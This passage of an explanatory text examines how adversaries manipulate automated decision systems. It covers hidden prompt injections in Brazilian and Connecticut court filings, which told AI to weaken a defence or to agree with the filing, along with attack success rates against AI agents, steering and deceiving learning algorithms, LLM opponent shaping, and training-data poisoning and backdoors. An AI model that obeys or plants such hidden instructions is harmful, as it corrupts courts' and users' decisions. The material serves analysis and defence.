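The adversary can also hide the text from people. Sagin, who heads a Brazilian state bar's AI commission, explains to lawyers in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most systems extract the characters stored in the file, whatever their colour or size, instead of processing the page as an image. A lawyer can see roughly what the software extracts by copying the whole document into a plain text editor, which takes about five seconds.

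### The labour claim in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished two lawyers for prompt injection. They had filed an employment claim worth about R$842,500 over matters such as overtime and severance pay. In white text on the petition's white background, they had instructed artificial intelligence to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received.

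Accounts differ on how the court found the sentence. According to Sagin, the judge noticed something odd about the document and changed the colour of the text. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, reports that Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, detected the text while the judge was reviewing the petition. He also cites a report by the news outlet G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms involving AI, the tool warned its user and left the decision to a person. These accounts can all be true if the software gave the warning and the judge then revealed the words.

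It is also debatable whose AI the lawyers were targeting. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, describes the hidden sentence as an instruction to the court's AI. But the defendant, not the judge, contests a petition, so the wording better fits an AI tool used by the opposing lawyer. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, reads the sentence as an attempt to get a superficial defence out of any AI used in the case. The court thought the lawyers may have been targeting both the court's AI and the opposing lawyer's.

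Nobody has shown that the sentence influenced any AI. The defendant never filed a defence, so there was no document for it to weaken, and the worker won part of the claim by default. The court still fined the lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250 or $16,000, and reported them to the bar. It held that the offence was complete once they filed the document containing the sentence, whether or not the trick worked.

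The case had practical importance for Brazil's courts. Sagin describes AI tools in many of them, including a tool in Mato Grosso that can switch between commercial models such as Claude and Gemini. Four weeks after the ruling, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the courts, sent them guidance on detecting and responding to hidden commands (*Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026*, 2026).

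In late June, an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 on a lawyer suspected of trying to manipulate AI, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). On 1 October, the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection, Maia (2026) reports in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attempted coup of 8 January 2023.

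### White space in Connecticut

In the American case, Matthew Elliott, a plaintiff without a lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that in late July 2026 he filed documents with tiny white text scattered through them, instructing any AI model that reviewed the filing to agree with it. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes a longer passage, which shows that Elliott wanted the denial of an earlier motion reversed.

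According to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without software when he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the documents on paper. Bush and Gray believe his decision of 6 August is the first in the United States to punish prompt injection aimed at a court. Elliott responded to the discovery with more hidden text, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip.

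Spader let the lawsuit continue but required Elliott to file everything on paper instead of electronically. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so there was no AI at the court to influence, but Spader, like the Brazilian court, treated the attempt itself as the offence.

Elliott told 404 Media that he had been auditing the court. He argued that nobody would discover the instruction if the court wasn't using AI, and that a reaction would show that it was. He was wrong that the instruction would go unnoticed without AI. His claim that a reaction would reveal AI use would be more convincing if he had asked for something harmless, such as an unusual word in the reply, instead of a ruling in his favour. His point about the sanction was better, since a clerk may scan a paper filing and make faint text readable by software again.

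404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it was a single test of a motion that might have failed anyway. Measuring the hidden text's influence would require running the filing many times with and without it and comparing the decisions.

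There may be more cases in both countries than the known ones, because a hidden instruction that worked might only make a summary slightly more favourable, which might not attract attention. The text stays in the file, however. Brazil's national repository already held 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023, according to Sagin, so investigators could search old filings for instructions missed at the time.

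### How often models resist

Developers have made simple injections much less effective, but an attacker can keep trying. Zou, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition to attack 22 AI agents (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, got an agent to break its rules. Yet 10 to 100 attempts were enough to make nearly every agent commit most of the violations the organisers had listed.

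Anthropic published similar figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On a test of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded about a third of the time, and with a hundred, about 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an adversary who has failed many times in one situation may be unable to succeed there.

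Several generations of models have appeared since, and 404 Media's test in 2026 fits the view that current ones usually detect crude injected instructions. Sagin agrees that models increasingly resist simple injections but maintains that no system is immune.

A litigant who can file only once would have poor odds against a model like that. An adversary that can buy access to the same commercial model would have better odds, because it could privately test a hundred versions of a document and submit the best one. That version might still fail, since the court or ministry adds its own instructions and may screen documents with other software first.

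### Whether checking the source would help

A forger, an adversary who alters a scene and a litigant who plants an instruction need to know different things about the algorithm. Checking where an input came from helps less than one might expect, because the sender is often genuine.

| Kind of input | What the adversary must know | Would confirming the sender stop it? | What would expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
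| Forged fact | Which facts count, and roughly how much | Only if the forger is an outsider | Comparing the record with the world |
| Altered scene | For subtle changes, the model or a good substitute. For crude ones, roughly what it learned from | No, the sensor is genuine | A person or a different type of sensor |
| Instruction in text | That a language model will read the document | No, the sender is entitled to submit it | Looking at all the text the software receives |

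If State B invents incident reports and sends them in the name of a State A border post, a system that accepts only authenticated inputs should reject them. The same system would not have caught the falsified interviews in Colombia, because they did come from the town hall, where officials had falsified them. Sending a second interviewer to a few of the households would have been more useful, and a simple search for duplicates would have been enough to find the 45,000 identical scores from one day.

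Checking facts doesn't help much against a planted instruction, because an instruction is neither true nor false, and every factual statement in the petition containing it may be true. But a court at least knows who filed the petition, so it can fine a lawyer or take away a plaintiff's right to file online. State A has no such power over State B. If it finds an instruction hidden in a report from State B, it can ignore the report, but State B can send another one the next day.

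## Misleading an algorithm that learns from its opponents

Letting a predictable rule learn from its opponents may make it harder to exploit, but an adversary who knows how it learns can still manipulate it. Software that recorded State B stopping at nine incidents every week could lower its threshold, and a court's system could get better at detecting hidden instructions. In both cases, though, a fixed rule still maps the whole record of past inputs to the next decision. An adversary who knows that rule can work out what the software would decide from any record, then act to create the record that leads to the decision it wants.

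### Pretending to want something else

In the artillery game, State A did best by committing to nearly even odds, which gave it a payoff of about 2.5 and State B about 0.5. State A could choose those odds only because it knew what State B wanted. Suppose it instead has to learn this by trying different odds and watching how State B responds. If State B responds truthfully, State A soon settles on the same odds.

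State B could instead keep its troops forward whatever State A tries. State A then concludes that State B always prefers to stay. In that case State A gets 1 by keeping its artillery forward and 0 by pulling it back, so it settles on leaving it there, and each state gets 1. This doubles State B's payoff and eliminates everything State A gained by moving first.

Misleading State A lowers State B's payoff only while State A is still learning. If State A tries withdrawing its artillery with certainty, State B gives up 1 by staying forward. State B gives up 0.5 if State A tries a 25% chance of keeping its artillery forward, and 0.02 if State A tries 49%, for a total of 1.52 over the three trials. Once State A has settled, State B gets 0.49 more per round than a truthful player would, so it benefits overall only if they play at least four more rounds.

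Once State A has settled on keeping artillery at the border, State B no longer has to pretend, because staying forward really is its best response. State A could watch for years without seeing State B act against its own interests.

State B could also tell a lie that harms State A less. It could act as if it would pull back only when State A was almost certain to do so. State A would then do best by pulling back and would get about 2, while State B would still get about 1. State A's loss therefore depends heavily on which lie State B picks, even though State B gains almost the same from each.

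### A poacher who hides the price

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies commitment games, also called Stackelberg games, in which a follower copies the behaviour of a different kind of follower. In the main example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas each day, and a poacher raids one of them. A poacher who runs into the ranger loses 1. In an ordinary season, a successful raid on either area is worth 1. When black-market prices shift, a successful raid is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2.

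If the ranger knows that area 1 has become valuable, it patrols there three-quarters of the time, and the poacher can't make an average profit in either area. In an ordinary season the ranger splits its time evenly. So when prices shift, the poacher goes on acting as if the season were ordinary. The ranger keeps splitting its time evenly, and the poacher raids area 1 for an average profit of

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

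The ranger's average result falls from 0.5 to 0. Gan and colleagues describe a different game in which a leader who allows for deception gets 0.5, while the result for a leader who takes the follower at face value can be arbitrarily close to 0.

Deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player commits first, the leader normally defects because it expects the follower to defect. If the follower convincingly pretends to value mutual cooperation for its own sake, the leader can safely cooperate, and both are better off. The follower has to keep cooperating to maintain the pretence, even though it would gain by defecting.

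A leader can limit the harm by deciding in advance what it will do for each kind of follower it might seem to face, allowing for the possibility that followers lie. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard. With *n* possible kinds of follower, no efficient method can guarantee much more than 1/*n* of the best achievable result in every game unless P = NP, which is widely assumed to be false. The problem becomes manageable when the number of kinds is small and fixed, as it is for the ranger.

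### Faking a zero-sum conflict

Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used patrol schedules based on commitment games. Such a schedule depends on what attackers want, and researchers have proposed learning this from how attackers respond to different schedules. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) worked out which preferences a clever attacker would lead the defender to infer.

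A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A but 1 from a successful attack on B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time, which makes the attacker indifferent between the targets. If the attacker chooses A, it gains 3/4 on average and the defender loses 1/4.

Now the attacker behaves as if A, too, were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks A. Its average gain rises to 3/2, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2.

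The attacker has faked a zero-sum conflict. Gan and colleagues proved that in security games like this one, an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play its *maximin strategy*, which gives the defender the best result it can guarantee against any attacker. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, every optimal lie leads the defender to it, and pretending that the conflict is zero-sum is one of those lies.

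The defender could have calculated its maximin strategy before collecting any data, because the calculation uses only the defender's own losses. The attacker therefore makes the defender's learning worthless. In the guarding game with the depot and the bridge, the conflict was already zero-sum, so an attacker would have had nothing to hide.

The proof relies on some generous assumptions. The attacker must be able to imitate any attacker who prefers success to failure. Gan and colleagues also leave out each side's losses during the learning phase, because they assume the defender will learn quickly and then use the result for a long time. The attacker must also keep up the imitation afterwards, even if it would gain more by attacking another target, because a sudden change would reveal the deception.

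### What a follower can make a leader believe

Outside security games, the best lie needn't push the leader down to its guaranteed minimum, as State B's gentler lie shows. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, found the exact limit for games with two players and finitely many actions. Write *M* for the most that the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. A follower can make the leader settle on a policy *x*, to which the follower then responds with action *j*, if and only if

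*u*(*x*, *j*) ≥ *M*,

where *u* is the leader's payoff.

A leader offered less than *M* would switch to the policy that guarantees *M*. But a follower can get the leader to accept a policy *x* that offers at least *M* by responding to every other policy in the way that hurts the leader most, since the leader then can't get more than *M* elsewhere. A leader might notice that no sensible preferences would produce such spiteful responses. However, Birmpas and colleagues proved that for every outcome that meets this condition, the follower can find ordinary-looking false preferences that lead to it.

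In the artillery game, *M* is 1, because State A can always get 1 by keeping its artillery forward. Both of State B's lies pass the test, as they leave State A with 1 and about 2, and State B can't get more than 1 from any lie.

A computer can find the follower's best lie efficiently, but a leader facing many possible kinds of follower has no quick way to compute the best answer. If several policies look equally good to the leader, the follower can adjust its false preferences so that only one looks best, and it can make the resulting loss in its own payoff as small as it likes. Birmpas and colleagues also give a two-by-two game in which a truthful follower gets a small amount *α* and a lying one gets 1. If *α* is 0.01, the follower gets a hundred times as much by lying.

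This all assumes that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen and colleagues dropped that assumption and let the follower learn the payoffs by trying out false preferences. State B could act first as if it always kept its troops forward, then as if it always pulled them back, and see that State A keeps its artillery forward both times. From these two experiments, State B learns which move State A prefers in each case. In general, the number of experiments a follower needs grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the game.

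The leader in this model responds to each set of preferences separately, without inferring that they all come from the same follower. This assumption fits a firm that can open hundreds of accounts on an online platform much better than it fits a state, because State B can't pose as a hundred different neighbours. The follower must also be able to check whether a given policy is among the leader's best responses to a given lie, and Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when it can't.

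### Two hundred weeks at the pass

An algorithm can also learn without modelling its opponent, by tracking how well each option would have done and favouring the one with the best record. Computer scientists call an algorithm *no-regret* if, in the long run, it does about as well on average as the best single option would have done over the same history. They call it *mean-based* if it gives very little probability to any option whose total score has fallen clearly behind. Many standard learning algorithms have both properties.

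Suppose that each week, State A's software sends a patrol to the coast, sends it to a mountain pass, or keeps it in base. State B either stages a decoy at sea or smuggles goods over the pass. The software adds up what each option would have scored so far and picks the option with the highest total.

| State A's patrol | State A's payoff if State B stages a decoy | State A's payoff if State B smuggles | State B's payoff from a decoy | State B's payoff from smuggling |
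|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pass | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Base | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

State B stages decoys for 100 weeks and then smuggles for 100 weeks. If the software starts at the coast, its totals develop like this:

| After week | Coast | Pass | Base | Where the patrol goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Coast |
| 110 | 0 | −90 | 0 | Base (or, for one more week, the coast) |
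| 199 | −89 | −1 | 0 | Base |

The hundred decoys give the pass such a bad record that the software never guards it, though State B uses it every week for almost two years. State B earns nothing in the first half and 200 in the second. If it had announced fixed odds for its weekly choice instead, it would have earned at most about 0.18 a week, or 36 in total.

If the software settles on the base at the tie, it earns a total of 0 over the 200 weeks, which meets its own standard because no single option would have earned more. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes this point about a similar two-phase plan and concludes that such learners are not necessarily "exploitable" but are more "predictable" than others. That distinction may not reassure an owner while goods are coming over the pass, since a patrol that switched to the pass at the right moment would have earned up to 110.

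*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows when a player gains from such steering. Under mild conditions, a player who knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner can earn nearly as much per round as it would from the best strategy it could openly commit to. It can't earn more than that in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two options. If the learner has three options, as in the smuggling case, and is mean-based, the player can sometimes earn more.

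A stricter kind of learning also closes the gap. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm checks each option separately, comparing what it earned in the weeks it chose that option with what another choice would have earned in those same weeks. In the example, guarding the pass in the 90 weeks when the patrol stayed in base would have earned 90 more, so the software would fail this test. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no opponent can gain more than the commitment benchmark against such a learner, though that outcome may still be bad for the algorithm's owner.

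### Hard to steer perfectly, easy to steer well enough

Finding the best way to steer a known learner is computationally hard. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find a near-optimal plan in every game against Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm. The result holds even if Hedge changes the probabilities of its actions very slowly.

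Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem stayed hard even when they let the steering player choose odds each round instead of single actions. An efficient planner can lose a fixed amount per round compared with the best plan, however long the game runs. In zero-sum games, by contrast, they found that a player who responds as well as possible to the learner's current odds comes so close to the best plan that the average difference per round approaches zero.

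The hardness proofs should give an algorithm's owner little reassurance. They rule out only a guarantee of near-perfect steering, and only in the worst cases among games whose number of options grows with the length of play. State B's plan at the mountain pass took almost no computing. It may not have been the best plan, but it earned more than five times as much as any announced odds would have.

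### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also exploit a learner without changing its own policy. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of policies that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' scores. In their version of the game, two players, X and Y, play repeated rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

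Suppose X wants its profit above the defection payoff of 1 to be three times Y's. X looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these odds:

| Previous round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
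| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the fourth column, divided by 26, gives the change in X's chance of cooperating, where the starting chance is 1 if X has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. After mutual cooperation, the chance goes from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. In the other rows the changes are −13/26, 7/26 and 0.

Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't go on rising or falling forever. The numbers in the fourth column must then average zero too, which means that

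*s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1),

where *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the players' average scores. Y's policy appears nowhere in this argument, so Y can't escape the equation by anything it does. Remembering more of the past doesn't help Y either.

Y can still choose where on the line their scores fall. If Y always defects, both get 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so Y averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and X averages about 3.73. Two players who always cooperated would get 3 each.

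An algorithm that only tries to raise its own score will therefore give in. Every improvement it finds moves both players up the line, and X gains three times as much as the algorithm does. Press and Dyson simulated this with a factor of 5, in which Y started from some policy and made small changes that raised its score. In every run, Y ended up with about 1.59 and X with 3.94, though they didn't prove that this always happens. X can "go to lunch", as they put it, and leave its policy in place.

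An opponent who understands the scheme may refuse to cooperate until X offers a better split. Refusing hurts both players, and it works only if X still adjusts its strategy to the opponent's play. Many people do refuse. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes experiments in which people cooperated much less with extortionate computer players, which outscored them but scored poorly themselves. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for longer and knew that they faced a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity there, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

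Chen and Fu also studied the reverse case, in which Y's policy is fixed and X adapts. Against what they call *unbending* policies, an extortioner earns less the more it demands, so its best choice is an equal split. One such policy is to repeat the last move if it scored well and switch if it didn't. If the game's payoffs give a lone defector and its victim less in total than two defectors get, an extortioner can even finish behind its opponent.

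So the side that adapts to the other's fixed policy tends to get the worse deal, much as a follower does when a leader commits to nearly even odds. A government that installs software to adapt to State B may be unknowingly giving up the leader's position.

### When both sides learn

Two learners that try to extort each other can reach a better result than either was aiming for. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The networks played half their games against each other and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen habits. They had to work out during play which kind of opponent they faced.

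This taught the networks to adapt to an opponent within a single game, without changing their weights, but it also made them vulnerable. When Weis and colleagues froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it, the new network learned to extort it. They then trained two of these extorting networks against each other, and each pushed the other to cooperate, until both mostly did.

The varied opponents were essential. Networks that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did networks that were told whom they were playing. The experiments covered only the prisoner's dilemma and used networks far smaller than a commercial language model, so they are weak evidence that two governments' systems would cooperate.

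### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried something similar with two copies of a small Google language model, gemma-2-2b-it. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every 20 rounds to improve its own score. The other, the *shaper*, saw a running count of the outcomes over five of these 20-round blocks and updated only after all five. It could therefore learn how its moves affected what the opponent would do after the opponent's next update, without being told the opponent's learning rule.

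The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone gets 4, and players who both defect get 1 each. The opponent could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it ended up with almost nothing. Press and Dyson's extortion never leaves the victim with so little, because the victim must still have a reason to cooperate. The shaper cut its own cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while so that its opponent still had a reason to cooperate, and then slowly withdrew the rest.

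In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they don't, so a player who tosses its coin fairly can't lose on average. Yet the opponent lost nearly every round. A no-regret learner can't lose like that for long in a zero-sum game, so an ordinary way of training a language model evidently doesn't provide the no-regret guarantee.

In chicken, a player who drives straight beats one who swerves, but both lose 5 if neither swerves. The shaper became aggressive early and forced its opponent to swerve. The stag hunt rewards coordination, with 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. Ordinary pairs usually hunted hares, while the shaper got its opponent to hunt the stag, and both gained. When the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate,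 and the opponent received 2.86.

The shaper's extra information alone doesn't explain these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current block, it did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. The shaper also succeeded whether its opponents started out more cooperative or less cooperative.

However, these were tiny games with single-word moves. The researchers tested only one small model, and larger ones might be better at shaping or at resisting it. The opponent also updated its weights after every 20 rounds with the same player. A ministry whose model stays fixed between releases wouldn't be exposed this way, though a system that retrains on its own recent cases might be.

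### Text written for machines to read

The methods described so far in this section require State B to deal with the algorithm directly. *Poisoning* means corrupting the data an algorithm learns from. Gan, Guo and colleagues regard their lying attacker as similar to a poisoner, because the defender trains on the attacker's false responses. But poisoning can also work without direct contact. Language models, for example, learn from text that developers gather from the open web, where any government can publish.

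The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing more than three million articles a year. Few people seemed to read them, so the group suggested that the articles might instead be meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

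In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues later got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Across four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the information was disputed.

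The questions probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network was known to have pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write it up as news. That is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Chatbots can also search the web while they answer, so a link to a Pravda site doesn't show that the network influenced the model's training. Neither study is strong evidence that a state has changed what a model learned.

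Alyukov and colleagues suggest that chatbots cite these sites mainly when little else exists on a subject. If so, publishing a lot matters less than choosing subjects that reliable outlets ignore. The Pravda network would struggle to outweigh everything written about a major war, but a few dozen articles might make up most of the coverage of a minor incident in a remote valley.

In laboratory experiments, a small amount of planted text has been enough for the narrower purpose of making a model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 planted documents were enough. The number hardly changed with the model's size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

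Making a model produce gibberish on cue is much simpler than making it favour one side in a border dispute, so 250 documents might not be enough for the latter. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. A state would have to get its text past the developers' filters, and it couldn't tell whether this had worked until a new model came out.

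## Lulling, provoking and threatening an automated state in a crisis

Unlike a firm that loses money to a clever trader, a state in a military crisis may not get the chance to fix its software after a mistake, because one false alert can start a war and one missed attack can lose one. Military planners therefore have a strong motive to shape an opponent's decisions, and Soviet theorists were studying how to do this long before governments used much software.

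### Reflexive control

In *reflexive control*, one side gives its opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent freely makes the decision the first side wants. The mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed the idea in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and Russian officers have worked on it ever since, according to *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004). The information can be true or false, as long as it leads the opponent to make the intended mistake.

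An officer who uses the method first studies the enemy commander's "filter", the ideas, knowledge and experience the commander uses to separate useful reports from useless ones. The officer looks for a weak point in it, such as a source the commander trusts too much. The officer then works out what picture of the situation would lead to the desired decision and supplies it through that source. The commander must reach the conclusion himself, so the officer has to keep his purpose secret.

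The enemy may be trying the same thing. Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the Russian theorists Thomas discusses, gave each side a degree based on how many layers of this thinking it takes into account. A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has a degree of zero. A side that models such an opponent has a degree of one, a side that models a degree-one opponent has a degree of two, and so on. The ten-incident rule has a degree of zero, so State B needs only a degree of one to beat it.

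Major General M. D. Ionov listed four groups of methods for influencing an enemy's decisions. A commander can put pressure on the enemy with threats and shows of force, or give him a false picture of the situation. He can distort the way the enemy decides, for example by publishing a misleading doctrine or repeating a routine until the enemy takes it for granted. He can also change how much time the enemy has. Having less time would rush the people who are supposed to check an automated system's decisions, even though the software itself decides in milliseconds.

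Leonenko thought computers could help either side. A computer can expose a deception by quickly comparing many reports, but it lacks a person's intuition that something is wrong. Thomas adds that Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors over Kosovo and got NATO to fire at fake targets.

There is much more theory about reflexive control than evidence that it works. Thomas's most detailed example comes from October 1993, when members of Russia's parliament were refusing to leave the parliament building. The security services reportedly let protesters overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation about storming the building and killing the parliament's speaker. Within minutes, the speaker and his main ally urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave President Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas heard this from an Interior Ministry lieutenant. Even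 if the account is accurate, the two leaders might have sent the crowd there anyway.

Thomas gives an even weaker example, citing a Russian colonel who disputed the reported account of the 1995 shelling of a Sarajevo market and saw it as reflexive control. The UN's war crimes tribunal later found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the shell. Some Russians also believe that the United States used reflexive control to lure the Soviet Union into ruinous spending on missile defence, but almost any expensive mistake could be attributed to an enemy in this way.

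A state can show that a message changed an opponent's decision only if it knows what the opponent would have decided without the message. If the opponent is a program, anyone with a copy can find this out by running it with and without the message, which is impossible with a general. Reflexive control may therefore suit software better than the human commanders it was designed for.

The theorists recognised the danger of relying on a prediction. Captain F. Chausov measured the risk of a plan as the difference between what it should gain if the enemy behaves as expected and what it guarantees whatever the enemy does. If a plan gains 9 when the enemy is deceived but only 2 when he isn't, the risk is 7. A plain plan that gains 4 in either case has no risk by this measure, and is the better choice if the enemy is likely to see through the deception.

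### Twenty signs of nuclear war

A state's own warning system can also mislead it, even if no enemy understands that system. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began an operation to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the KGB and East German intelligence worked on it together until 1989.

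The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, launched the effort despite a lack of evidence that NATO intended to attack, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington. In February 1983 the KGB sent its station chiefs a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive considers many of these very poor signs of an attack, though others, such as activity at missile depots, could have been informative.

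Some invented figures show the trouble with counting such signs. Suppose a system watches for twenty of them, each of which turns up by chance in 10% of ordinary weeks, and raises an alarm when it sees at least five at once. If the signs are independent, this happens in about 4.3% of ordinary weeks, or roughly twice a year. Now suppose that real preparations for war are under way in one week out of 1,000, and that the system catches them 90% of the time. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is

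(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.043) ≈ 2%.

Real signs aren't independent either, since one large military exercise can produce many of them in the same week. The KGB's instructions made this worse by warning that the West would probably disguise an attack as an exercise, so an ordinary exercise looked like evidence of an attack. The officers had also been told what to look for, and the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes a network so primed to report suspicious activity that conditions were "ripe for a false alarm".

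A computer model added to the problem. A special KGB unit used it to compare the strength of the two sides, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015. The model was meant to warn Soviet leaders if their country fell so far behind that attacking first might be justified. It used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a passage of the review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. But nobody had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so the KGB had no real cases to check those weights against.

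New events were easy to fit into the theory. A former KGB officer quoted by the Nuclear Museum recalled that when President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in March 1983, KGB leaders felt it "jibed beautifully with the RYAN concept".

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge saw signs of this and did not respond. The Advisory Board thought they were right, although they had acted on instinct. If both sides had tied their forces to rules like State A's, each side's software would have counted the other's alerts as further signs of war.

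Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. In 1984 American intelligence agencies dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, but the Advisory Board later concluded that the fear had probably been genuine. The National Security Archive agrees but notes no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

RYAN only advised Soviet leaders. The United States added to their fear by sending aircraft towards Soviet airspace and turning them back at the last minute. According to an official American history quoted by the National Security Archive, these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." But the Americans meant to frighten Soviet leaders in general and, as far as anyone has shown, weren't trying to match RYAN's list. A rival with a copy of that list could have done far more to frighten them.

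### A reputation for restraint

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports an experiment in which language models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the opponent would do, and chose a *signal* (what the state announced) and an *action* (what it did). The signal and action could differ, and neither side saw the other's choices until both had committed.

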